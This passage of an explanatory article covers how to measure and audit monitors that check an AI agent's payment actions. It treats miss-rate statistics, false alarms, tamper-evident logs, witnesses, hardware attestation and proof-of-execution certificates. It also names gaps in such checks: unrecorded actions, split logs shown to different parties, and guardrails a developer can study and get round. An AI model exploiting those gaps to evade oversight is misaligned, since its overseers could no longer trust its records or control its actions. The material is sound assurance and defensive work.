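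A miss needn't ruin the result if the vendor reports it. One miss in 1,000 splits gives an upper bound of about 0.47% on the miss rate. If the vendor then corrects the monitor, the second test needs new splits, because rerunning the same 1,000 would show mainly that the correction works on splits the engineers have already seen. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fix can also introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure.

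A miss rate also applies to each breach separately, but a dishonest employee may try many times. At a miss rate of 0.3%, 100 attempts have a 26% chance of getting at least one split through, unless an alert leads someone to stop the employee first. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem in testing whether AI agents can complete dangerous tasks. In its example, an agent has failed ten times at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Similarly, the invoice company's risk depends on what happens to an employee after the first alert.

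### When a thousand tests count as twenty

A tester who needs 1,000 splits is more likely to write 20 templates and have software make 50 splits from each, varying the supplier, date and amount, than to write every split by hand. If the monitor treats all the splits from one template alike, the tester has in effect run only 20 tests. The upper bound is then about 14% instead of 0.3%, which would allow 28 misses a month.

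Tests from the same template are usually partly correlated. If the correlation were 0.1, a standard correction from survey sampling would make the 1,000 tests worth about 170 independent ones, with an upper bound of roughly 1.8% on the miss rate. The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean record, because there are no misses to check for clustering. The tester has to argue from how the splits were made, and an auditor should ask for the number of templates as well as the number of tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report from earlier work that even small departures from independence can significantly affect such assessments.

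The seeded splits must also resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from test results depends on this, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. A vendor's result from a wholesaler with 300 suppliers may therefore be of little use to a builder with 5,000.

Nearly all the real splits the invoice company knows about are ones the monitor flagged, so a tester who copies them will plant the kind the monitor already catches. If a tenth of real splits run through two related suppliers, and neither the test nor the monitor allows for this, the monitor will miss 20 splits a month while the test report shows a bound of 0.6. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the step from prepared tests to real use the "transport assumption" and state that the audit doesn't test it. An error rate measured on a fixed set of tests also may not hold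 against someone who learns what the monitor catches and adapts.

Randomly sampling real traffic would remove the doubt about whether test cases resemble it, but breaches are too rare for this to give a useful limit on misses. If accountants checked 3,000 random actions that the monitor had permitted and found no split, the upper bound on the share of permitted actions that are missed splits would be 0.1%. Over a month's traffic, that allows for nearly 2,000 missed splits, ten times as many as the company has in total. Checking a sample of payments just under 10,000 euros would find splits faster, but the measured rate would apply only to those payments.

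Adversarial testing, in which experts look for splits that the monitor misses, finds weaknesses that random tests would take years to hit. But the testers choose cases because they are hard, so the share that the monitor misses isn't its miss rate for ordinary breaches. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same point about software in general. Finding a failure shows that the software can fail, but neither finding one nor finding none establishes how often it fails in use.

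### How low a miss rate anyone can show

A vendor who advertises "99.999% detection" claims a miss rate of 1 in 100,000. Supporting that claim takes about 300,000 independent, representative tests without a miss. At 200 real splits a month, the invoice company would need 125 years to see that many.

Safety engineers have known about this limit since at least 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that had run for some time without failing. An observer who knows nothing else about the program should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Such an observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting a billion more.

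Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a flight system with a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The expected time to the first failure is more than a million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't make this testing practical. In one of their calculations, the last bug that engineers had to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear.

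The same paper allows for an exception that fits a payment monitor. A system that gets few inputs in use but can process test inputs very quickly may be testable even at extreme levels. VeriWeave handled about 370 requests a second on one machine, and at that speed 300,000 tests would take less than 15 minutes. It is harder to write 300,000 splits that differ in ways that matter and to know the right answer to each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, where they looked back at their earlier paper and noted that fast computers had made very extensive testing feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the source of right answers mattered more. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

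An assessor who has read the monitor's code or knows the vendor's record can combine that evidence with the test results using Bayesian inference, which updates a probability as evidence arrives. The assessor has to assign a probability to every possible miss rate, and these probabilities may be too optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, then calculates with the least favourable probabilities consistent with those statements.

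A programmer can read the approval rule's code in an afternoon. Suppose that, after reading it, an assessor is 90% sure that the rule's miss rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and makes no claim about the other 10%. If the monitor then correctly holds 1,000 independent trial payments above 10,000 euros, Salako and Muhammad's formula gives a worst-case probability of 99.1% that it will also hold the next 200 such payments. The worst case places the other 10% on a miss rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is low enough to survive 1,000 tests fairly often and high enough to create a real risk of a miss in the next 200 payments. An assessor who had not read the code and began by treating all miss rates as equally likely would reach only 83% after the same tests, and would need about 22,000 clean tests, or about 21,000 more, to reach 99.1%.

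The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software engineering was full of strong claims for particular methods with little evidence behind them. Starting from ignorance, even ten successes in ten uses of a development method justify only 11/12, or 92%, confidence that the eleventh will succeed. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed an experiment to test a theory in which assurance work supports confidence that software has no faults, and this confidence supports a prediction of how long it will run without failing. Prior evidence therefore helps most with the rules that were already easiest to check, because confidence that there are no faults is at least conceivable for a comparison with 10,000 euros but not for the splitting classifier, which everyone expects to make some mistakes.

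### Error rates measured so far

Published error rates for monitors need careful reading because their denominators differ. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues divide both misses and false alarms by all 150 scenarios, of which annotators judged that 80 should be allowed and 70 denied or sent to review. VeriWeave allowed none of the 70, a miss rate of zero, with an upper bound of 4.2% if the scenarios were independent and representative. It sent 30 of the 80 permitted actions to review, which the paper reports as a false-review rate of 20%, but this is 37.5% of permitted actions. Dividing by all scenarios can also make misses look rarer. A simple access-control system in the same comparison had a published false-allow rate of 9.3%, but it allowed 14 of the 70 actions it should have stopped, or 20%.

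Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, had the same error counts as VeriWeave. Gemma 4 31B, a language model asked to judge the scenarios directly, sent only one of the 80 permitted actions to review and also allowed none of the other 70. It sent three actions to review that the annotators would have denied outright. On this set, the language model was as safe as the fixed rules and caused far fewer unnecessary reviews. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues still prefer fixed rules for the final decision because an auditor can replay them, and they attribute the rules' extra reviews to a cautious policy. The test used one model, one prompt and 150 invented cases, so it doesn't settle which approach is better.

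VeriWeave did better on a much larger benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, where it was 98.9% accurate and allowed no forbidden actions. But the software that generated the correct answers used the same ideas about evidence and review as the monitor, so the test shows mainly that the monitor follows its own design. The researchers rightly based their error margins on the 30 runs of the generator instead of treating the 60,000 cases as independent draws from real life. They also removed the controls one at a time. Without the check on supporting evidence, the monitor wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases. Many cases in the benchmark therefore depend on that check, but the result doesn't show how common such cases are in a company.

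Koch cites WebGuard, in which leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web. At that rate, the invoice monitor would miss more than 80 splits a month. Koch also cites ToolSafe, whose guardrail reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average and raised the completion of harmless tasks by about 10%. That reduction doesn't imply a miss rate of 35%, because the number of harmful calls also depends on how often the agent attempts them. The Aegis monitor blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on its miss rate, but only if the attacks were independent and typical.

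None of these figures transfers directly to invoice splitting, but they give buyers reason to doubt a vendor who promises a miss rate far below any in the literature and has no large test to support it.

### Twenty thousand false alarms a month

Of the agent's 2,000,000 monthly actions, 1,999,800 aren't splitting breaches. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor wrongly flags about 20,000 of them. Even if it also catches all 200 splits, only about 1 alert in 100 is real.

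| False alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alerts that are real, if all 200 splits are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.001% | 20 | 10 in 11 |

At two minutes per alert, 20,000 false alarms take about 670 hours, or a month of full-time work for four people. The vendor can reduce the number of false alarms by having the classifier score only payments and skip lookups. If one action in 20 were a payment, a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a month, and one alert in six would be real. So the operator needs to ask which actions the 1% refers to.

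The vendor also has to quote both error rates at the same threshold, since lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose the company's staff can read 2,000 alerts a month. At a low threshold, the monitor misses 2% of splits and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It raises about 20,200 alerts, of which 196 are real, so staff who read 2,000 at random find about 19 splits. At a high threshold, it misses 20% of splits but has a false alarm rate of 0.05%. It then raises about 1,160 alerts, and staff can read them all and find 160 splits, about eight times as many as at the low threshold. Reading the highest-scoring alerts first would remove most of the difference, if the monitor shows staff the scores.

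Those scores can also mislead when splits are rarer in use than in the training data. Suppose a classifier is trained on a set in which half the examples are splits, and 90% of the payments it scores at 0.9 in that set are splits. If only one action in 10,000 completes a split in use, the same score corresponds to a probability of less than 1 in 1,000. The operator should ask whether the vendor has adjusted the scores for how rare splits are and, if not, use them only to rank actions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found that the trust scores VeriWeave gives to documents were poorly calibrated, and advise against reading them as probabilities.

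Rarity also makes some performance targets too easy to meet. Mavračić's payments card sets a target of at most 1% of payment attempts violating the policy over 30 days. A company that makes more than 20,000 payments a month could miss all 200 splits and still meet it. The same card sets a target for staff to handle 95% of escalated cases on time. With 20,200 alerts, about 1,000 could be late, including every alert about a real split. His card for a medical triage assistant sets a better target, which is that clinicians later judge 90% of escalations to have been warranted. For the invoice monitor, this would allow about 22 false alarms a month, or a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 90,000.

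A vendor can measure false alarms with little work. Of the agent's more than 60,000 permitted actions a day, accountants have to examine only those the monitor flags. To measure misses, the vendor has to plant splits or search through payments that raised no alert, which probably explains why vendors have better evidence about false alarms.

The effect of frequent false alarms on reviewers is harder to measure. Alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention after many false alarms, could plausibly lead a reviewer to dismiss a real split as another false alarm. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could also lead an accountant to assume that a payment without an alert is fine. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many reviews may lead staff to bypass the monitor or approve mechanically, and Koch expects people to bypass controls that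 make a system unusable. Both claims rest on experience and common sense, since neither paper measured how reviewers behave.

Tired reviewers could easily let through more splits than the classifier misses. If the classifier misses 0.3% of the 200 splits each month and a tired reviewer wrongly dismisses one real alert in five, about 40 splits go through, and the monitor had flagged nearly all of them.

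The operator can measure this by adding seeded splits to the ordinary queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and counting how many they dismiss. If the reviewers handle 60 out of 60 correctly, the upper bound on their miss rate is about 5%, on the same assumptions as before. The operator should spread the seeded splits over several weeks, include busy afternoons at the end of the month, and keep their number small. With 200 real splits among 20,000 false alarms, adding 500 seeded ones in a month would more than triple the share of alerts worth reading, so the reviewers would be more attentive during the test than after it.

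## Records: unaltered, complete and true are three different claims

An auditor has to rely on the monitor's log to count the alerts that reviewers dismissed or the payments that the monitor held in March. Vendors can make such a log tamper-evident, though they like to call it tamper-proof. Someone with access to the disk can still change an entry, but other people can detect the change. Even an unaltered log may lack entries for some payments, and some of its entries may have been wrong when the monitor wrote them. Most of the cryptography that vendors advertise deals only with alteration.

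### From three entries to a signed log

Suppose that one morning in March the invoice company's log gains three entries about a 12,000-euro payment:

1. At 9:02 the monitor held the payment.
2. At 9:40 the head of accounts payable approved it.
3. At 9:41 the gateway released it.

In June, somebody wants entry 2 to show a different name.

A hash function computes a fingerprint of a file, called a hash. The usual choice is SHA-256, which gives a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows how to find two different files with the same one. If the auditor noted the hash of entry 2 in March, she can recompute it in June and see whether the entry has changed. But if the hash is stored only beside the entry, a forger can replace both, and they will still match.

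A hash chain ties the entries together. Writing e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the entries and H for the hash function, the software computes

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃).

Changing entry 2 changes h₂, and therefore h₃. A forger who corrects only h₂ leaves a mismatch at h₃, but one who also recomputes h₃ makes the whole log consistent again. Only someone who kept the old h₃ elsewhere will notice. An outsider can therefore protect millions of entries by keeping one 32-byte value, but the chain gives no protection if nobody keeps that value.

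Removing entries from the end of the log is even easier, because the first two entries and h₂ still form a valid chain without entry 3. The memory system for AI agents described in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) therefore writes the number of entries and the latest hash to a second file. If someone shortens only the log, it no longer matches that file. The paper calls this a "same-host integrity aid, not a remote trust anchor", since anyone who controls the computer can edit both files. If the software fails to write the second file, it logs the failure and continues running.

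A Merkle tree does the same job as a chain with much shorter proofs. The software hashes each entry separately and then hashes the results in pairs:

a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃)
ab = H(a, b)
root = H(ab, c)

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the auditor the entry and the value ab. She hashes the entry to get c, combines it with ab, and compares the result with the root she already holds. She never sees the other two entries, which is useful when they contain suppliers' bank details.

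When a fourth entry with hash d arrives, the new root is H(ab, H(c, d)). To show that the new log extends the old one, the operator gives the auditor a consistency proof, which consists of ab, c and d. She recomputes the old root from ab and c, and the new root from all three values. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both logs.

The saving is trivial with four entries. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, worked out the method for large logs whose operator nobody trusts. By their figures, proving that one event is present in a log of 80 million takes 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain and 3 kilobytes with their tree. Each proof for the invoice company's 2,000,000 monthly entries would need about 21 hashes, or under 700 bytes.

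Neither structure stops a forger from rebuilding everything and presenting a new root. A digital signature makes that harder. The monitor signs each root with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A forger without the private key can't produce a signature that passes this check, provided the auditor got the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise the forger could sign the new root with his own key and put the matching public key in the log.

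Whoever holds the signing key can alter the log and sign it again, and at most companies the operator holds the key. Old signatures also remain valid. If an administrator restores Friday's copy of the log on Monday, the restored log has a genuine signature and was complete on Friday, but it lacks Monday's entries.

### What a witness adds

A witness is an independent party that keeps a signed copy of the log's latest state, which makes later rewriting detectable. This copy, called a checkpoint, contains little more than the number of entries, the root and the operator's signature. The witness asks for a consistency proof between the last checkpoint it accepted and the new one, and countersigns the new one only if the proof holds. The invoice company's accounting firm could act as a witness without learning any supplier's name.

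In *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, Mih (2026) proposes rules for such an arrangement. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and has no official standing. Operators who publish checkpoints must declare the longest interval between them, so that a missing checkpoint is a warning. A witness that the operator runs doesn't count. When a consistency proof fails, the witness must treat the failure as evidence that someone changed the log, not as a glitch to retry.

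Mih also forbids operators from claiming witnessed status for entries after the last checkpoint a witness confirmed. If the invoice company sends a checkpoint every hour, about 2,700 entries build up without outside protection before the next, and someone who acts at 9:45 can still remove the 9:41 release before the ten o'clock checkpoint. Sending a checkpoint every minute would reduce the number to about 45.

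A company can still deceive its readers by keeping two logs. It shows its auditor one in which the head of accounts payable approved the payment, and its insurer another in which nobody did. Each log is consistent and properly signed. If both readers require a countersignature from the same honest witness, the company can get only one version countersigned, but if they rely on different witnesses, it can show each witness a different version. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), a project that builds public logs of signatures, pointed out that a countersignature shows only that nobody presented a second version to that witness, not that no second version exists. Readers therefore need several independent witnesses, and someone has to compare what the witnesses hold.

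| Attack | Hashes alone | With a signature | With one honest witness | With several, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one entry and leave the hashes | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Rewrite the whole log, without the key | Missed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Rewrite the whole log, with the key | Missed | Missed | Exposed up to the last checkpoint | Exposed up to the last checkpoint |
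| Cut off the end | Missed | Missed if an older signed state survives | Exposed up to the last checkpoint | Exposed up to the last checkpoint |
| Show two parties different histories | Missed | Missed | Exposed if both histories reach that witness | Exposed unless the operator keeps all the witnesses apart |
| Never record an event | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Record something false | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

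Crosby and Wallach insist that a log isn't tamper-evident if nobody examines it, whatever its structure. Their guarantees also depend on having at least one auditor whom the operator can't corrupt. A buyer should ask who last requested a consistency proof, and when.

### Events that nobody recorded

A well-documented fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents, illustrates the row on missing events. On 4 July 2025, a security researcher noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and reported its contents without leaving the usual entry in the audit log, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft reportedly fixed the fault on 17 August and chose not to notify customers, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. The researcher described a missing entry, although heise online, in the headline of *AI assistant*,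 accused Copilot of having "falsified access logs". Hashing, signing and witnessing every line of that log would not have revealed the fault. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs later found that some changes to the settings of Copilot Studio agents produced no log event, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged.

Mih's draft lists "completeness" among the things a witnessed log establishes, meaning that no entry is missing from the range the operator committed to. The draft also says, in the same section, that the log can't show that the operator added every record, or that no second log exists. A vendor's brochure that quoted only the first statement would overstate what the log establishes and mislead most readers.

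Outsiders can force a record to be complete by refusing to deal with anything unrecorded. Web browsers rely on certificates to tell a real website from a fake one, and the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) describes public logs for those certificates. Browsers are eventually meant to reject any certificate missing from the logs, so the companies that issue certificates would have to log them all. A bank could similarly refuse any payment from the invoice company's agent that arrived without proof of a log entry. This would stop an unlogged payment even if it had bypassed the monitor.

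### Answering first or writing first

A bank that asks for proof of an entry also needs to know whether the entry would survive a power cut. Software normally writes to memory first, and the operating system copies the data to disk a little later.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) explains how a monitor can lose the record of an action it has permitted. Suppose the monitor answers "permitted" and writes its record afterwards. The gateway may send the payment within a millisecond. If the power fails before the record reaches the disk, the money has left and no trace of the decision remains. Background tasks, queues and later cryptographic proofs don't solve this, because each leaves an interval between the answer and the stored record. The monitor can close the interval only by finishing the write before it answers, which makes every action wait for the disk. So no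 vendor can truthfully promise both that the monitor answers before writing anything and that every record survives a crash.

Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, shows the operator's choice in a signed receipt issued with each decision. The receipt contains the record's number and a field stating whether the record has reached storage. In buffered mode, the software passes the record to the operating system, responds immediately and sets the field to "false". In two slower modes, it first forces the data to storage and sets the field to "true" only if that succeeds. If a write fails, the software stops instead of leaving a gap in the numbering. After a restart, it discards a half-written final record but rejects a log with a damaged complete record or a missing number.

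Besides helping with crashes, the receipts could keep the operator from quietly dropping records. If the gateway forwarded each receipt to the bank with the payment, the bank could later demand the matching record.

To measure the cost, Beshane compared four modes: a bare policy check with no record, buffered records, and two ways of forcing each record to storage. He combined them with three numbers of parallel workers (1, 4 and 8) and three sizes of request, and repeated each combination 20 times, which makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 720 conditions of 1,000 measured requests each. He chose the headline comparison in advance, with four workers and requests of 2,048 bytes:

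| Mode | Requests per second | Median delay | Delay exceeded by 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check, no record | 1,717,597 | 0.001 ms | 0.003 ms |
| Buffered record | 27,193 | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Record forced to storage (data only) | 240 | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms |
| Record forced to storage (full) | 244 | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms |

Forcing each record to storage cut throughput to about 242 requests a second, roughly 112 times slower than buffering. Adding workers barely changed total throughput, because the records have one global order and only one worker can write at a time. Each write takes about 4 ms, so the wait per request rose from about 4 ms with one worker to about 16 ms with four and about 32 ms with eight.

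This guarantee adds little delay for the invoice company. Its 2,000,000 actions a month average less than one a second, and even five times that rate is under four a second. The slow modes could handle about 60 times that higher rate, and a supplier won't notice a 4-millisecond delay. Buffering records for such a customer saves time that nobody needs. A business that checks thousands of actions a second does have to choose between speed and the guarantee, and might keep a separate, forced log for payments and buffer the lookups.

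The exact figures come from one computer, an Apple M4 Pro, running one simple policy that searches text for a pattern. Another disk could be several times faster or slower. The "true" on a receipt also depends on the operating system and disk storing data as their makers promise. The argument about order doesn't depend on the hardware and is the more useful half of the paper.

The paper also corrects its predecessor. Earlier in 2026, Beshane published a journal article on the first RuntimeGuard-AI, which promised to produce zero-knowledge proofs (explained below) in the background, and reported performance results for that design. The prototype he released didn't reproduce those results. The new paper treats this as a failure of the design, withdraws the claims and removes the proof component, which it describes as a dummy unrelated to the policy check. He then rebuilt the smallest system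 whose claims he could test end to end. Few vendors publish comparable corrections, and a buyer who relied on the first article could have discovered the problem only by running the code.

Only narrow claims about the records hold up. An administrator with full control can replace the program, the keys and the log together. Unless outsiders keep receipts or checkpoints, someone can restore an older copy of the whole log, and the holder of the signing key can maintain two versions. The monitor also records the user identity and time supplied by the caller without checking either.

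### Did the blocked payment stay blocked?

A record that survives the crash shows what the monitor decided, but does not by itself show whether the decision took effect. Ordinary logs tend to combine the two in one line, such as "payment blocked".

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, proposes a record format that keeps them apart. It has four kinds of record. A decision record reports what the monitor decided, a control record that an instruction was sent or received, an execution record what the executing software did, and an effect record what somebody observed afterwards. None of them implies the next. Suppose the invoice company's agent tries to pay 7,000 euros to a supplier who isn't on the approved list:

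| Record | What it would report | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The monitor decided to block the payment | The instruction never reached the gateway |
| Control | The gateway received the instruction | The gateway had already sent the payment |
| Execution | The gateway suppressed the payment | The report is wrong, or a retry went through |
| Effect | The bank's overnight list shows no such payment | The supplier was in fact approved, and the monitor used an old list |

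A record's weight as evidence depends partly on who wrote it. The monitor's record that it sent the instruction doesn't show that the gateway received it, which only the gateway can report. An effect record must state whether the observer was also the executor. A gateway that confirms its own work adds little compared with a separate service that reads the bank's list. Under AIREP, an observer counts as independent only if the person checking the records has accepted its identity and key as independent.

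Control and execution records also contain hashes of the action somebody authorised and the action the software carried out. If the agent changed a supplier's account number after a human approved the payment, the two hashes would differ, as long as they cover the account number. Matching hashes show that the two reports agree, but don't prove that the payment took place.

Separately from these four kinds, each record earns one of three assurance classes:

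- **AIREP-Core:** the record has the right structure and its hashes are consistent. Anyone could have made it, and a forger can produce an entire consistent chain.
- **AIREP-Authenticated:** in addition, it has a valid signature from a key that the checker accepts as the producer's. If the checker's list shows that key as revoked, the record falls back to Core, whatever date it bears.
- **AIREP-Witnessed:** in addition, an accepted independent witness has signed a recent state of the chain, so nobody has cut it short of that point.

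A high class does not indicate the stage. A decision record can be fully witnessed even if the payment went out despite the decision. The last line of Abak's summary of the layers lists real-world truth as "Not established by AIREP".

Each check on a set of records returns one of five results: SATISFIED, FAILURE, MISSING, NOT_EVALUATED or INDETERMINATE. Suppose the file on the blocked payment contains everything except an observation from the bank. The check for an effect record returns MISSING, and the overall summary is INCOMPLETE. If the file has no list of every gateway the instruction was meant for, the check for whether all of them received it returns NOT_EVALUATED. If the payment is marked as suppressed in one execution record and executed in another, with nothing to show which came first, the result is INDETERMINATE. Separating these last three results is more useful than returning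 a single "undecidable" because the auditor responds to each differently, by asking the operator for the missing record, getting the list of gateways, or telephoning the bank.

Like RuntimeGuard-AI, AIREP is the work of one independent researcher, and its paper acknowledges that outsiders have tested it little. Emek Can Doğru wrote software that produces records for version 0.1.2, and both of the project's own checking programs accepted its output on the first attempt. The exercise also showed that version's signature rules were ambiguous. Joel Hillier, of the company Certisyn, wrote an independent checking program for version 0.2. Its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. In the other case, the program did not evaluate a signature because the key was already revoked, but the test package listed PASS as the expected result for that signature. Abak attributes the mismatch to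 a mistake in the package.

The package that Hillier received included the expected answers, so the test wasn't blind. The two outsiders also worked on different versions, so their results don't show that one person's records would pass another person's checker. The 54 successful release checks are the project's own, and nobody has carried out a comprehensive independent security audit. The project also has no measurements of speed or storage.

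### Proving which code ran

A signature shows which key signed a record, but not what software was using the key. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that every field in a signed record comes from the software whose trustworthiness is in question. If somebody swapped the classifier for a cheaper one, the new software's records would still carry valid signatures.

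Trusted hardware can provide evidence about the software running on it. Omega, the cloud system that runs agents behind a protected check, already used it to report which software had loaded. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also ties the report to each answer. The developer runs the agent and a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent reads and writes, inside a protected area of a server. When the guardrail loads, the hardware platform computes a hash of the program. For each answer, the platform signs a document containing that hash and a hash of the input and output. A user who has the guardrail's published code can compute the expected hash and compare it with the signed one.

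In simulated attacks, this comparison caught all 10 attempts with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered document and all 100 with an altered answer. Running inside the protected area increased response time by 34% on average, and the server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with about one cent for an ordinary small server.

The guardrails themselves were much less impressive. On a set of conversations that included toxic ones, the content filter missed 46% of the unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The hardware would have issued a valid proof for each miss. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should interpret or advertise such a proof as proof of safety. They also warn that a malicious developer can study the published guardrail and find ways around it. This is a problem for the invoice monitor because its vendor has good reason to keep the classifier's threshold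 secret.

Sokolov would attach similar hardware evidence to the log itself. In a small experiment, the checker accepted a good report, detected a change in the measurement standing in for the model, and rejected an old report and a forged outcome. But the security chip was a software imitation and the "model" was a label in its memory, so the experiment shows that the messages fit together but doesn't test the strength of real hardware. With a real chip, Sokolov says, the auditor still has to trust the hardware's maker and whoever appraises the reports.

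A zero-knowledge proof replaces that trust with a mathematical proof that a stated calculation gave a stated result, while hiding some of the inputs. The invoice vendor could publish a hash of its threshold, mixed with a random value so that nobody can guess the threshold, and then prove for each payment that the classifier's score fell below it. The auditor would learn that the vendor hadn't changed the threshold since the test, without learning what it was. For AI models, such proofs still take so much computing that Jin and colleagues call them prohibitive. A buyer also needs to know what calculation the proof covers, because the dummy component in the first RuntimeGuard-AI could have produced valid proofs of an irrelevant calculation.

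Both techniques would considerably strengthen the assurance case's premise about versions, because they can establish that certain code ran on certain inputs and gave a certain output. They can't establish that the inputs were true. If the payment history lacks last week's first 9,000 euros, the classifier will score the second 9,000 as harmless, and the proof that it did so will be valid. A proof that a rule ran would also be valid if the rule compared 9,500 pounds with a limit in euros.

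### A certificate for the whole run

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine several of these pieces and state precisely what the combination rests on. Both work at the company AlphaBitCore. Their design starts from a contract, a file that fixes who may act, which actions they may take, under which version of the policy and during what period. The software records each step in a signed hash chain and keeps the inputs needed for replay. A validator then checks five things:

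- a valid, unrevoked contract authorised the run;
- every action with an outside effect had its own earlier permission, which covered that action;
- nothing that followed from a refusal had an effect;
- the chain and its signatures are intact;
- the stored inputs and versions match their hashes.

If all five hold and the records are well formed, the system can issue a certificate.

Under the third check, which the paper calls "null effect on deny", validation fails if the log shows a refusal and then a payment that followed from it. If the payment took place but wasn't recorded, the log shows only the refusal, and validation passes. Rhodes and Kang therefore prove completeness only under strict conditions. Only one component can hold the credentials for making changes, it must get a sealed receipt from the recorder before each change, and the recorder's signing key must not have been stolen.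 At the invoice company, only the gateway would have the bank password.

Their main theorem assumes that the keys are safe and limits the chance that an attacker obtains a valid certificate for a run that broke one of the guarantees:

P(valid but wrong) ≤ tiny cryptographic terms + ε(unrecorded effect) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock error).

The cryptographic terms cover forged signatures and hash collisions, and are negligible with good algorithms. The other three depend on how well the company runs its systems. If the head of IT estimates a 2% chance that someone will use a stray copy of the bank password, the theorem can't guarantee a risk below 2%, however strong the signatures are. Most marketing for such systems focuses on the cryptographic terms, which are already close to zero.

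In the tests, the validator received 10,000 attempts to bypass the gateway and 10,000 altered records, and it rejected every one. Rhodes and Kang write that these numbers "confirm the mechanism, not a security property". The validator could reject the bypass attempts because they appeared in the record as actions without a permission, but a real bypass might not appear in the record at all.

The system added about 2.7 ms to each run on a single computer, including 0.8 ms for the recorder to seal its records. Beshane's forced writes took about 4 ms each on a different machine, so a buyer should ask whether "sealed" means the record would survive a power cut.

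A certificate will also be valid for a harmful action if the contract permits that action, as Rhodes and Kang acknowledge. If the invoice company's contract contains the rule about two invoices within seven days, an employee who splits an invoice and submits the two parts eight days apart will receive a valid certificate for both payments.

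## Who the auditor is, what they may see and how sure they can be

An auditor who receives only the certificate has no reason to question two payments made eight days apart. She would have to compare the contract with the written policy and ask an accountant about the invoices to find the problem. Two honest auditors can reach different conclusions about the same monitor because one had more access or time. Readers of an audit report need to know how much work supports its conclusion, and accountants have standard wording for this.

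### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, allows two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company obtained approval for its March payments above 10,000 euros, in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the company made such payments without approval." An auditor who had looked at very little could truthfully write the second sentence, though it sounds nearly as reassuring as the first.

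The standard gives no percentage for either level, and even reasonable assurance often rests on samples. Suppose that six of the invoice company's 300 payments above 10,000 euros in March went out without approval, and the auditor checks 25 of the 300 at random. The chance that she sees none of the six is

(275/300) × (274/299) × (273/298) × (272/297) × (271/296) × (270/295) ≈ 0.59.

She would have to check 117 payments to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software can compare all 300 with the approval records in seconds, so a contract for auditing a monitor should require the full comparison. It should reserve sampling for work that needs human judgement, such as deciding whether two invoices are a split.

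Buyers of business software are more likely to see a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as availability and privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), security adviser Jeff Brown says a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". Such a report covers only the controls in its scope, and only for that period.

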